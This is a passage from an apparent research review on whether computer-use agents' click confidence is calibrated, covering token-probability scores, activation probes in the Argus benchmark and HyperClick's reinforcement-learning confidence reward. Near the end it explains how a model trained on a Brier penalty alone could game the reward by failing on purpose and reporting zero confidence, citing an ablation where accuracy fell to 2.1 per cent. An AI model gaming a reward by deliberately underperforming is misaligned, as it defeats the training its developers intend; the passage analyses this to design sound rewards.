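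The abstention results give a better estimate of accuracy. If the agent holds back the half of its clicks that PACE rates less confident, it avoids 78.6 per cent of its errors. The other 21.4 per cent are in the half it carries out, where they make up 19.0 per cent of clicks, or 9.5 per cent of all clicks. The overall error rate is therefore 0.095 / 0.214 = 0.44, and the accuracy is about 0.56. The same calculation with coordinate entropy in place of PACE gives an accuracy of 0.55.

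The published percentages also suggest that this set contains about 880 clicks. The most confident 5 per cent are 97.7 per cent correct, which matches 43 out of 44 clicks. Five per cent of all 1,581 clicks would be 79, and no whole number out of 79 rounds to 97.7 per cent. EvoCUA-8B's accuracies for the most confident 10, 20 and 50 per cent also fit a set of about 880. The main results include only clicks with exactly three digits per coordinate, so the set should be smaller than 1,581.

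If both accuracies are right, only about 10 per cent of the remaining roughly 700 clicks were correct. That is so low that many of the failures may have been answers the scoring program couldn't read as a click, rather than ordinary misses. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *HyperClick* that the treatment of unreadable answers is one reason their accuracies differ from published ones. This matters because software can catch an unreadable answer without a confidence score.

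If the mean token probability is also about 0.83 on the smaller set, EvoCUA-8B is overconfident by 0.28 there, compared with 0.48 in the table. It isn't clear whether the mean is the same on both sets.

The figures for MAI-UI-8B have a milder form of the same problem. Its selective accuracies are consistent with a set of about 1,000 clicks, on which its perfect-ranking ceiling implies an accuracy of about 0.61. With the same mean probability, the difference between mean probability and accuracy would be 0.33. The developers' *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) puts the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro at 0.658, which would reduce the difference to 0.28.

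EvoCUA-8B's ScreenSpot-v2 figures are also inconsistent. Its abstention percentages fit a set with 79 wrong clicks, but an accuracy of 0.910 on all 1,272 instructions implies about 114. The small differences in the table's ScreenSpot-v2 rows are therefore only approximate. The overconfidence on ScreenSpot-Pro is too large for any of these corrections to eliminate, but 0.28 is a safer estimate of it than 0.48.

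### Why the average barely moves

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, found that Qwen2.5-VL models are often uncertain about coordinate digits even on the everyday software in ScreenSpot-v2. On that benchmark, 71.5 per cent of coordinate tokens had a probability below 0.6, while 78.1 per cent of the other tokens had a probability above 0.9.

The formatting tokens that inflate the average also make it much less sensitive to changes in the digits' probabilities. Suppose an answer has six digits with an average probability of 0.6 and 14 formatting tokens at 0.99. If the digits' average falls to 0.4 on harder software, the mean over all 20 tokens falls only from 0.87 to 0.81.

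The effect is stronger if the agent writes out its reasoning before it clicks. With 94 other tokens instead of 14, the same fall in the digits' probabilities lowers the mean from 0.967 to 0.955. The mean for MAI-UI-8B changed by about as little, so its digits could have become much less certain on ScreenSpot-Pro without much effect on the mean.

Leaving out the formatting tokens doesn't fix the calibration, however. If 71.5 per cent of coordinate tokens have probabilities below 0.6, the mean over coordinate tokens can't exceed 0.715 × 0.6 + 0.285 × 1 = 0.71. Liu and colleagues report accuracies on ScreenSpot-v2 of 82.1 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.1 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the coordinate-only mean would be underconfident by more than 0.1 for either model.

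This is to be expected with large buttons, which a click can hit even if the lower digits of its coordinates are wrong. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the same two models have accuracies of 16.1 and 24.9 per cent, so a mean coordinate-token probability near 0.71 would be far too high.

### Overconfidence in other models

Zhang and colleagues found overconfidence in a wider range of models on ScreenSpot-Pro, including general-purpose models and models trained for computer use. Both token confidence, measured from the probabilities of the coordinate tokens, and the confidence the models stated when asked were higher than accuracy. The UI-TARS models followed combined instructions poorly, so the researchers asked them for the click first and then, in a second turn, for a confidence between 0 and 1.

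They then checked whether clicks with high stated confidence were more accurate. Their measure appears to be the percentage of clicks above a confidence threshold that are correct, though they call it "average precision", a term from object detection. The table compares this percentage with each model's accuracy in their own replication.

| Model | Accuracy, all clicks (%) | Confidence threshold 0.5 (%) | Confidence threshold 0.95 (%) |
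|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Doubao | 13.0 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 35.4 | 34.8 | 40.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 37.6 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2 | 37.6 | 40.4 |

A calibrated model would be right at least 95 per cent of the time in the last column, but none of these models gets above 41 per cent. For most of them, raising the threshold hardly improves accuracy. UI-TARS-7B gains less than two percentage points when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, is a partial exception. Its most confident clicks are noticeably more accurate than the rest, though nearly four in five of those clicks are still wrong.

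Zhang and colleagues also report a baseline ECE of 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B and 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but they don't say outright whether these figures use token confidence or stated confidence. If all the bins are overconfident, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which would be about 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 0.97 for UI-TARS-7B.

These ECEs depend on the set-up. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 22.5 per cent, Liu and colleagues 24.9, and Kumar and colleagues 27.4. If the confidence scores were the same, this difference in accuracy alone would change the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 0.05. The baseline ECEs cover only ScreenSpot-Pro, where these models are overconfident, so we can't tell from them whether the models are better calibrated on everyday software.

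### Unfamiliar software or small targets?

One explanation for these results is that agents are overconfident on software they rarely saw in training. But ScreenSpot-Pro also has smaller targets and higher resolution than ScreenSpot-v2, and these differences could cause the same pattern even if the software were familiar.

Suppose an agent's clicks scatter around the centre of the right control with a standard deviation of 15 grid units on each axis. Nearly all would land inside an average target from the original ScreenSpot, which is 142 units wide, but only 38 per cent would land inside one from ScreenSpot-Pro, which is 26 units wide. The agent would assign the same probabilities to the coordinate digits in both cases, so a confidence score based on those probabilities would match accuracy on at most one of the two benchmarks.

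Accuracy by type of software gives a rough test of the two explanations. *AutoFocus* (2026), which proposes a way to search a screenshot more closely when the model is uncertain, lists results for several existing models on ScreenSpot-Pro's six software groups.

| Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | UI-TARS-7B | UI-TARS-72B | UI-Venus-7B | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 53.5 | 54.8 | 67.8 | 79.6 |
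| Scientific | 50.0 | 45.7 | 57.9 | 69.3 |
| Development | 36.1 | 40.8 | 49.8 | 63.9 |
| Creative | 32.8 | 39.6 | 41.9 | 50.4 |
| Operating systems | 24.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 51.0 |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) | 18.0 | 17.2 | 49.0 | 58.2 |

Operating systems are among the two lowest-scoring groups for all four models, between 16 and 26 percentage points below scientific software. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main problem, because Windows, macOS and Linux should be familiar to the models. Icons make up a similar share of the targets in both groups (45 per cent for operating systems and 43 per cent for scientific software), so the mix of targets doesn't explain the gap. The operating-system targets might be smaller, but these results don't include target size.

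The CAD row is better evidence that training matters. UI-Venus-7B is 31 points more accurate than UI-TARS-7B on CAD software but only 8 points more accurate on scientific software, with the same screenshots and targets for both models. Perhaps UI-Venus-7B was trained more on programs similar to the CAD software. It could also be better at hitting small controls, if those are especially common in CAD software.

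Icons are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collect, UI-TARS-7B hits about 95 per cent of text targets and 87 per cent of icons on ScreenSpot-v2, but 47.8 and 16.2 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro. An agent can often find a text label by reading it, but it has to know what an icon means, so unfamiliar symbols would produce a larger drop for icons, as would smaller icons. Li and colleagues, who built ScreenSpot-Pro, report that 62.6 per cent of its targets are text, so unfamiliar icons can't explain the whole drop in accuracy.

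### What happens when the agent zooms in

Zooming in enlarges the target without changing the software. OS-Atlas-7B, an older open-weight agent model, is 18.9 per cent accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro when it answers once from the full screenshot. In the results collected in *MHVF* (2026), the same model reaches 40.2 per cent with ReGround, which crops the screenshot around the first answer and asks again. It reaches 49.7 per cent with DiMo-GUI, another method that needs no extra training.

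Stronger models benefit too. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, the 32-billion-parameter version of MAI-UI improves from 67.9 to 73.5 per cent. *AutoFocus* reports that its search method improves all its base models in all six groups of software. In the *MHVF* comparison, GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping scores highest, at 87.9 per cent.

A large part of the errors on specialist software must therefore have a cause other than the models' unfamiliarity with the programs. Target size may not explain all of these errors, because a crop also removes similar-looking controls from view and the method gives the model a second attempt. More importantly, these results measure only accuracy. If token confidence rises with accuracy after a crop, the agent could remain just as overconfident.

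Training on the benchmark's own screenshots also helps, but the gain is smaller. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each benchmark's screenshots and instructions, without the correct answers, then tested it on the same tasks. For each task, they sampled 16 clicks, treated the one with the highest coordinate-token confidence as a provisional answer, and trained the model to avoid clicks far from it. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 33.8 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 88.1 to 92.1 per cent on ScreenSpot-v2. The larger gain on ScreenSpot-Pro would be expected if familiarity matters, but ScreenSpot-Pro also has more errors to fix, and the training may just have made the model better at clicking in general.

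### Low accuracy at ordinary resolution

UI-Vision shows that a benchmark doesn't need very large screenshots to be difficult. Its average screenshot is about the size of an ordinary monitor, yet all four open-weight models that Kumar and colleagues tested are less accurate on it than on ScreenSpot-Pro. The three API-only models in the same study are more accurate on UI-Vision.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision |
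|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.274 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.447 | 0.282 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.407 | 0.214 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.583 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.367 | 0.485 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.341 | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.313 | 0.444 |

The reversal makes it hard to rank the benchmarks by how unfamiliar their software is. The API-only models may have had more training data on UI-Vision's open-source programs, or they may lose more detail when they process very large images. UI-Vision's crowded screens and indirect instructions could also cause errors on programs that are well covered in a model's training data. Low accuracy on UI-Vision is therefore weak evidence of unfamiliarity, although it shows that extreme resolution isn't the only cause of low accuracy.

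### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary target size and familiarity independently. Target size is easier to vary because operating systems let users enlarge the interface. Annotators could capture the same window at 100, 150 and 200 per cent scale and reuse the same instructions. They would need to keep the layout and the screenshot's resolution the same, since a larger interface often moves or hides controls.

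Familiarity is harder to control because developers seldom disclose which applications appear in a model's training data. One option is to use a model with fully public training data. Another is to compare a well-known application with one that has similar controls but was released after the model's training ended. The instructions for both applications should also have the same mix of text and icons.

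The researchers would report accuracy, mean confidence over coordinate tokens and ECE on the same clicks for each combination of application and interface size, and count unreadable answers separately. If small targets cause the overconfidence, it should shrink as the interface gets larger, by about the same amount in both applications. If unfamiliarity causes it, the new application should show more overconfidence than the well-known one at every size. Both effects could appear together.

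Such a test would also need more clicks per application than ScreenSpot-Pro's average of under 70. With so few clicks and an accuracy near 0.5, chance alone would typically shift the result for one application by 0.06, which is large enough to hide modest differences in calibration. With 400 clicks per condition, the typical shift would fall to 0.025.

Kumar and colleagues have released records of individual clicks and confidence scores for their models on all four benchmarks. Researchers could match those clicks to the annotated target boxes and compare confidence with accuracy on targets of similar size. If most of the difference in calibration between ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro disappeared, small targets would be the likelier cause. Any remaining difference could come from the instructions, the crowding of the screen or the models' training.

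## Do estimators trained on the model's internal activations predict wrong clicks better?

Estimators trained on the model's internal activations are usually better at ranking clicks by how likely each is to be wrong. In Argus, the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026, a score computed from the model's activations gave the best ranking in 13 of 16 combinations of open-weight model and dataset. There is much less evidence that these scores are well calibrated.

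Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a vector, often with several thousand entries. The model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's vector, so that vector holds all the information in them and may hold more. A classifier trained on the agent's past mistakes might use this extra information to recognise confident mistakes that token scores can miss, such as a click on Save As instead of Save.

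### Building a probe

To build a probe, a developer runs the agent on tasks with known target boxes and labels each click correct (1) or wrong (0). During each run, the developer saves the activations from a chosen layer and reduces them to one vector per click, for example by averaging over tokens. The developer then fits a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, without changing the agent.

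The agent writes a new click as usual, and the classifier then turns the saved vector into a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra time, whereas sampling requires running the model several more times.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It gives each entry of the vector h a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

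Suppose the vector has only two entries, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The sum is 1.0, so the probe gives the click a 0.73 chance of being correct. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

Azaria and Mitchell introduced a larger probe in 2023, called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes SAPLMA as a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. If the activation vector has 4,000 entries, the first hidden layer has about a million weights, while logistic regression has only 4,001 parameters. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses SAPLMA's output as a confidence score. To apply the probe to clicks, developers train it on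 correct and wrong clicks instead of true and false statements.

The developer must also choose which layer to probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained separate probes on five layers of two 32-layer models, from the middle to the end. *LUMOS* (2026), which applies SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions, tries different layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a held-out set. Kumar and colleagues use only the last layer, so a probe on an earlier layer might do better than theirs.

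### Learning from disagreement between samples

A semantic-entropy probe is trained on a different label, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For clicks, Kumar and colleagues count samples within 50 pixels of each other as the same answer. If all five sampled clicks agree, the entropy is zero. If three land on one button and two on another, it is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67.

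But generating so many answers takes a lot of compute, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids most of this computation by training logistic regression to predict from the activations whether the entropy will be high or low. The developer still has to sample repeatedly on the training tasks but doesn't need to know which answers are correct, so training a probe for clicks wouldn't require target boxes.

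The version in Argus probably does need labels. Kumar and colleagues describe it only as logistic regression on the hidden state, without naming the target it predicts. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.883, while semantic entropy itself reaches only 0.505, which is close to chance. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would be unlikely to do so well, so the results look like those of a linear probe trained on clicks labeled correct or wrong. The label-free version may still be untested on clicks.

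### Measuring distance from correct clicks

Mahalanobis distance doesn't train a classifier. It measures how far a new activation vector h lies from a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty scores, gives the formula:

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference vectors vary little. For example, a deviation of 2 in one entry adds 2² / 4 = 1 to the distance if that entry's variance is 4, but 2² / 0.25 = 16 if its variance is 0.25.

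Work on text usually measures these distances from the training data, without labels for correctness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats them as measures of how familiar an input is, not as confidence in a particular answer. Kumar and colleagues appear, from their notation, to fit the mean and covariance only to correct clicks, which requires the same correctness labels as training a probe.

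The plain distance is close to useless for predicting wrong clicks. Its AUROC in Argus ranges from 0.386 to 0.581 and is below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 combinations, so wrong clicks often lie closer to the centre of the correct clicks than correct ones do. *Rainproof* (2022) notes that the formula assumes a single cluster, while activations from text generation form several. The distance may do poorly on clicks because activations for menus, icons and text fields also form separate clusters.

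Relative Mahalanobis distance works much better. It subtracts the distance to a broader background set:

RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) extended this idea from classifiers to models that generate text. Suppose the activation is a single number with a variance of 1, correct clicks average 0, and all clicks together average 1 because the wrong ones have higher values. Clicks at 2 and −2 both have a plain distance of 4, although only the first lies towards the wrong clicks. The relative distances, which subtract the squared distance to the average of all clicks, are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 9 = −5, so the first click gets a much higher risk score.

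Kumar and colleagues found that the subtraction raised AUROC by 0.18 to 0.47 in all 16 combinations, bringing it to between 0.681 and 0.863. If both sets have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the relative distance becomes a weighted sum of the entries of h, as in logistic regression. That would explain why the relative distance and the linear probe often give similar results.

### The Argus comparison

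Argus covers 27 scores and four open-weight models on the four benchmarks introduced earlier. Five scores use activations and five use token probabilities. The others use sampled clicks, sampled clicks combined with token probabilities, attention weights, the model's stated confidence, or changes to the instruction or screenshot.

Kumar and colleagues split each dataset at random, using 20 per cent of the clicks to fit the probes and 80 per cent for testing, and average the results over 50 splits. If they used every task, they fitted the probes on about 316 clicks for ScreenSpot-Pro, 254 for ScreenSpot-v2 and 113 for OSWorld-G. The table shows the best AUROC from each kind of score.

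| Model and benchmark | Best token score | Best activation score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.741 | 0.817 | 0.764 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.865 (hybrid) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-G | 0.758 | 0.786 | 0.785 (hybrid) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-Vision | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.812 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.664 | 0.764 | 0.751 (hybrid) |
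| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.804 | 0.889 | 0.806 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 0.751 | 0.838 | 0.792 (hybrid) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-Vision | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.791 (hybrid) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.842 (hybrid) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.780 | 0.877 | 0.837 (hybrid) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-G | 0.718 | 0.863 | 0.799 (hybrid) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, UI-Vision | 0.770 | 0.818 | 0.825 (hybrid) |
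| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.738 (hybrid) |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.780 | 0.881 | 0.780 (hybrid) |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.729 (attention) |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, UI-Vision | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.699 (hybrid) |

The best activation score beats the best token score by 0.076 on average, with leads ranging from 0.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.11 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B. On ScreenSpot-Pro, most of that variation comes from the token scores, which range from 0.780 to 0.873 across the four models, while the activation scores all lie between 0.877 and 0.889.

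A developer could choose SAPLMA without having to guess which activation score to use, since it beats the best of the five token scores in 15 of the 16 combinations. SAPLMA and the linear probe differ by no more than 0.015 in all but one combination, so SAPLMA's extra layers add little. A weighted sum of the last layer's activations seems to capture most of what these probes can learn from that layer.

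UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-v2 is the clearest exception. The best estimator there is a hybrid of token confidence and agreement among five sampled clicks, with an AUROC of 0.842, while SAPLMA reaches only 0.762. The more likely reason is that sampling works unusually well for this model, reaching 0.808 even without token probabilities. A shortage of errors to learn from is a less likely explanation. At an accuracy of 0.878, the fitting set has only about 31 wrong clicks, but POINTS-GUI-G-8B has even fewer on the same benchmark, about 11, and its probe reaches 0.843.

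Activation scores have a smaller advantage when they are used to decide which clicks to reject. Kumar and colleagues measure how well each score works for rejecting up to half of the clicks, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. An activation score leads in 10 of the 16 combinations on this measure, compared with 13 on AUROC. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, sequence probability scores 0.879 and the best probe 0.861, although the probe has the higher AUROC. A developer who plans to reject clicks should therefore compare the scores on rejection rather than on AUROC.

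Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 1,581 clicks, random variation in which tasks the benchmark includes typically shifts an AUROC near 0.88 by about 0.01, the same size as the probe's lead for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The estimated difference between the two methods is somewhat more precise than that because both score the same clicks. Kumar and colleagues' significance tests treat the 50 splits as independent evidence even though they all reuse the same clicks, so a difference of 0.006 between SAPLMA and the linear probe gets a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The leads of around 0.1 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B are far too large for this problem to matter.

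Combining scores sometimes helps. Kumar and colleagues put pairs of scores, such as SAPLMA and agreement among samples, on a common scale and averaged them. The average beat the best single score in 19 of 64 trials.

### Bad clicks or hard tasks?

Probes need few training examples. On a single split, SAPLMA reached 0.884 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro whether it was trained on 10 or 50 per cent of the clicks. On ScreenSpot-v2, it reached 0.848 with 10 per cent, which would include only about six wrong clicks. Six errors can't cover many kinds of mistake, so the probe is probably using some fairly simple feature that wrong clicks share.

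That feature could be task difficulty. On ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, UI-TARS-7B is about three times as accurate on office software as on CAD software. A score equal to the model's average accuracy for the type of software on the screen would have an AUROC of about 0.66, assuming six groups of equal size. A score based only on whether the target was text or an icon would also reach about 0.66. Activations should encode both the software type and the target type, and a probe could combine them.

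Such a score is useful if the agent keeps working in the same applications, because clicks in CAD software are riskier for this model. But it can't identify which click is wrong among several similar tasks in the same application. Argus's random splits put clicks from the same applications in both the fitting set and the test set, so they can't separate the ability to recognize risky applications from the ability to recognize wrong clicks within an application.

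In *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of text, a classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed to separate true from false negated ones because it had learned a feature that matched truth only in its training examples. Azaria and Mitchell checked for a similar problem by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. A developer could run the same check on ScreenSpot-Pro by holding out one of its 23 applications at a time. Argus does not include this check or test a probe on a benchmark or model other than the one that supplied its training clicks.

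The probes also have more information in this comparison, because each one learns from labelled clicks on the same benchmark while the token scores use fixed formulas. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from training on labels, which would also help a classifier that uses token probabilities. A developer without labelled clicks can use a token score but can't train a correctness probe.

### Ranking well without being calibrated

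Kumar and colleagues report that several activation scores remained badly calibrated on OSWorld-G even after recalibration with isotonic regression, with ECE above 0.40. Isotonic regression maps risk scores to error rates, with the constraint that a higher score never gets a lower error rate. They link the poor calibration to the scores' extreme values and the small fitting sets.

The small fitting set can't fully explain an ECE above 0.40. If the developer ignored the score and gave every new click a confidence equal to the average accuracy on the 113 fitting clicks, the ECE would typically be about 0.05, because chance would put that average about 0.05 from the accuracy on the test clicks. The recalibrated scores were therefore much less well calibrated than a constant would be.

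A possible cause is that the probe and the isotonic map in Argus are fitted on the same 20 per cent of clicks. With 113 clicks and several thousand activation entries, even a linear probe can separate the correct clicks from the wrong ones perfectly, even if it has learned nothing general. The isotonic map then assigns a probability of 1 to one range of scores and 0 to the other. If the probe classifies only 75 per cent of new clicks correctly, the ECE is about 0.25.

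Plain Mahalanobis distance could do even worse. A set of 113 clicks varies in at most 112 directions, and new clicks also vary in thousands of others. Unless the developer corrects for this, every new click can have a much larger distance than the correct clicks in the fitting set, and the map may give all of them a confidence of zero. The ECE would then equal the model's accuracy, which on OSWorld-G is above 0.5 for three of the four models.

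To avoid this problem, the developer can keep some labelled clicks out of the probe's training and use them only to fit the map. If labels are scarce, the developer can use them more efficiently by training a probe on four-fifths of the clicks, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating until every click has a score from a probe that never trained on it. The developer then fits the map to those scores.

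Kumar and colleagues checked all 80 combinations of activation score, model and benchmark. The activation score with the highest AUROC for a given model and benchmark never had an ECE above 0.40, so the high ECEs don't show that the best-ranking probes are badly calibrated. However, a probe with an ECE of 0.30 would also fall below that threshold and still be a poor guide to risk.

Kumar and colleagues also found that recalibration changed ECE less for token scores than for activation scores. This doesn't show which had the lower ECE afterwards, and the paper has no table of ECE or Brier scores by method. Their software computes both measures from the released records, so other researchers could calculate these scores without running the models again. The most useful comparison would be between SAPLMA, the linear probe and sequence probability on each model, with separate labelled clicks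 for fitting the probe and the recalibration map.

### What a comparison with PACE would need

Argus doesn't test the place-weighted score PACE, and the PACE paper doesn't test probes, but both include token scores computed over the whole response, which allows a rough comparison. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE beats the better of two whole-response averages by 0.093, 0.021 and 0.053 on the paper's three main agents, an average of 0.056. In Argus, activation scores beat the best token score on the same benchmark by 0.073 on average. Because the two studies use different models and sets of clicks, the 0.017 difference doesn't show which approach is better.

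A direct comparison would have to use the same agent. Three of the four Argus models are Qwen2.5-VL models or build on them, and place weights made the ranking worse for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. EvoCUA-8B and MAI-UI-8B would be better choices because both are open-weight and already have PACE results.

The comparison would also need both scores for the same greedy clicks and one rule for handling unreadable answers. The main PACE results cover only clicks with three-digit coordinates, so the comparison could test the probe on those clicks too and report the share of clicks excluded.

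The comparison should also account for labels, which the probe uses and PACE does not. The researchers should add a logistic regression trained on the entropies of the six digits, using the same labelled clicks as the probe. They should choose the probe's layer using only those clicks, and exclude some applications entirely from training. If the logistic regression matched the probe, the labels would explain the probe's lead over ordinary token scores. If the probe still ranked clicks better than the logistic regression in the excluded applications, that would be good evidence that activations contain information about errors that the digit entropies miss.

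## Can an agent be trained to report a calibrated confidence with each click?

Training can make an agent's stated confidence much more informative, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the confidence match the agent's accuracy on specialist software. The main attempt for clicks is HyperClick, which Zhang and colleagues at Xiaomi published in October 2025 and later revised. It trains an agent to write a confidence after every click. The training requires the model's weights and a large set of labelled clicks. Using the confidence afterwards requires only the agent's output, whereas a probe needs the model's activations every time.

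The revised paper reports an ECE of 0.249 for HyperClick on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three models without this training. HyperClick's error is much lower but still large.

### Three rewards

A HyperClick agent writes the click's coordinates between one pair of tags, then a confidence from 0 to 1 between another, so the click is already in the text when the model computes its confidence. The agent writes no reasoning first because Zhang and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning makes grounding worse.

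The method uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same screenshot and instruction, a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Each score is the sum of three rewards. The format reward checks the tags, and the correctness reward is 1 for a click inside the target box and 0 for a miss. The third reward depends on the stated confidence c and a target value T:

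confidence reward = 1 − (c − T)²

For a miss, T is 0. For a hit, it follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the centre of the box:

T = exp(−½ × [(dx / σx)² + (dy / σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the click's distances from the centre, and σx and σy are a quarter of the box's width and height. T is therefore 1 at the centre, 0.61 halfway to one side and 0.14 at the side, whatever the size of the box.

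The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each output with a group of outputs for the same task. It subtracts the group's average total reward from the output's total reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that output. HyperClick uses groups of eight. The table shows a hypothetical group of four and omits the format reward, which is the same for all four outputs.

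| Output | T | Stated confidence | Correctness reward | Confidence reward | Total minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at the centre | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.73 |
| Hit halfway to one side | 0.61 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | +0.65 |
| Miss, low confidence | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.30 |
| Miss, high confidence | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | −1.07 |

Training discourages the confident miss by far the most. But the cautious miss also gets a below-average reward, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that standard GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Training therefore makes the cautious miss's sensible confidence of 0.2 less probable along with its bad coordinates. This should roughly even out over many samples, because a given click gets the same correctness reward whatever confidence follows it, but it still adds noise to how the model learns confidence.

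### Why squared error rewards honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a simpler target for text questions, where T is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Their reward is the correctness score minus the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, the average of the squared penalty (q − y)² is 0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × q². This average is 0.20 when q is 1, 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.16 when q is 0.8, which is the minimum. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and y, its average would be 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest when q is 1. The model would then learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

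The reward also has to discourage deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the average Brier penalty is p(1 − p). This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model trained on the penalty alone could score perfectly by always failing and reporting a confidence of 0. Adding the correctness score changes the average reward to p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

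Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded scoring rules and show that it fails for the logarithmic score, another common rule that rewards honest probabilities. With that score, an honest answer with p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate failure would earn zero.

HyperClick's experiments seem to include a case of this. In the revised paper, training on the confidence reward alone reduced accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 to 2.1 per cent. The first version reported 48.0 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro with the confidence reward but without the correctness reward, almost the same as for the full method. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the later one matches the mathematical prediction.

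### What the Gaussian target teaches instead

For any target T, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (c − T)² = (c − average of T)² + variance of T

Only the first part depends on c, so the best c to report is the average of T. If T is 1 for every hit, that average is the probability of a correct click. With HyperClick's target, the average is the probability of a hit multiplied by the average of T among hits.

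If a click has an 80 per cent chance of landing in the box and T averages 0.8 for hits, the best report is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This average arises if clicks scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the box's width and height. If hits were spread evenly over the box, T would average only 0.36, so even an agent certain to hit would do best to report 0.36.

An agent that learned this target perfectly would therefore be underconfident. Recalibration could correct this if T had the same average among hits for every click, but it may not. Suppose the agent has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right icon and always clicks close to an icon's centre, so that T averages 0.95 for hits. Its best report is 0.57. On a wide menu row, it might have a 95 per cent chance of a hit but land anywhere in the row, so its best report is 0.34. The click that is more likely to be correct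 gets the lower confidence, and recalibration that preserves the order of the reports cannot fix this. Such reversals should be rare if the agent nearly always clicks near the centre.

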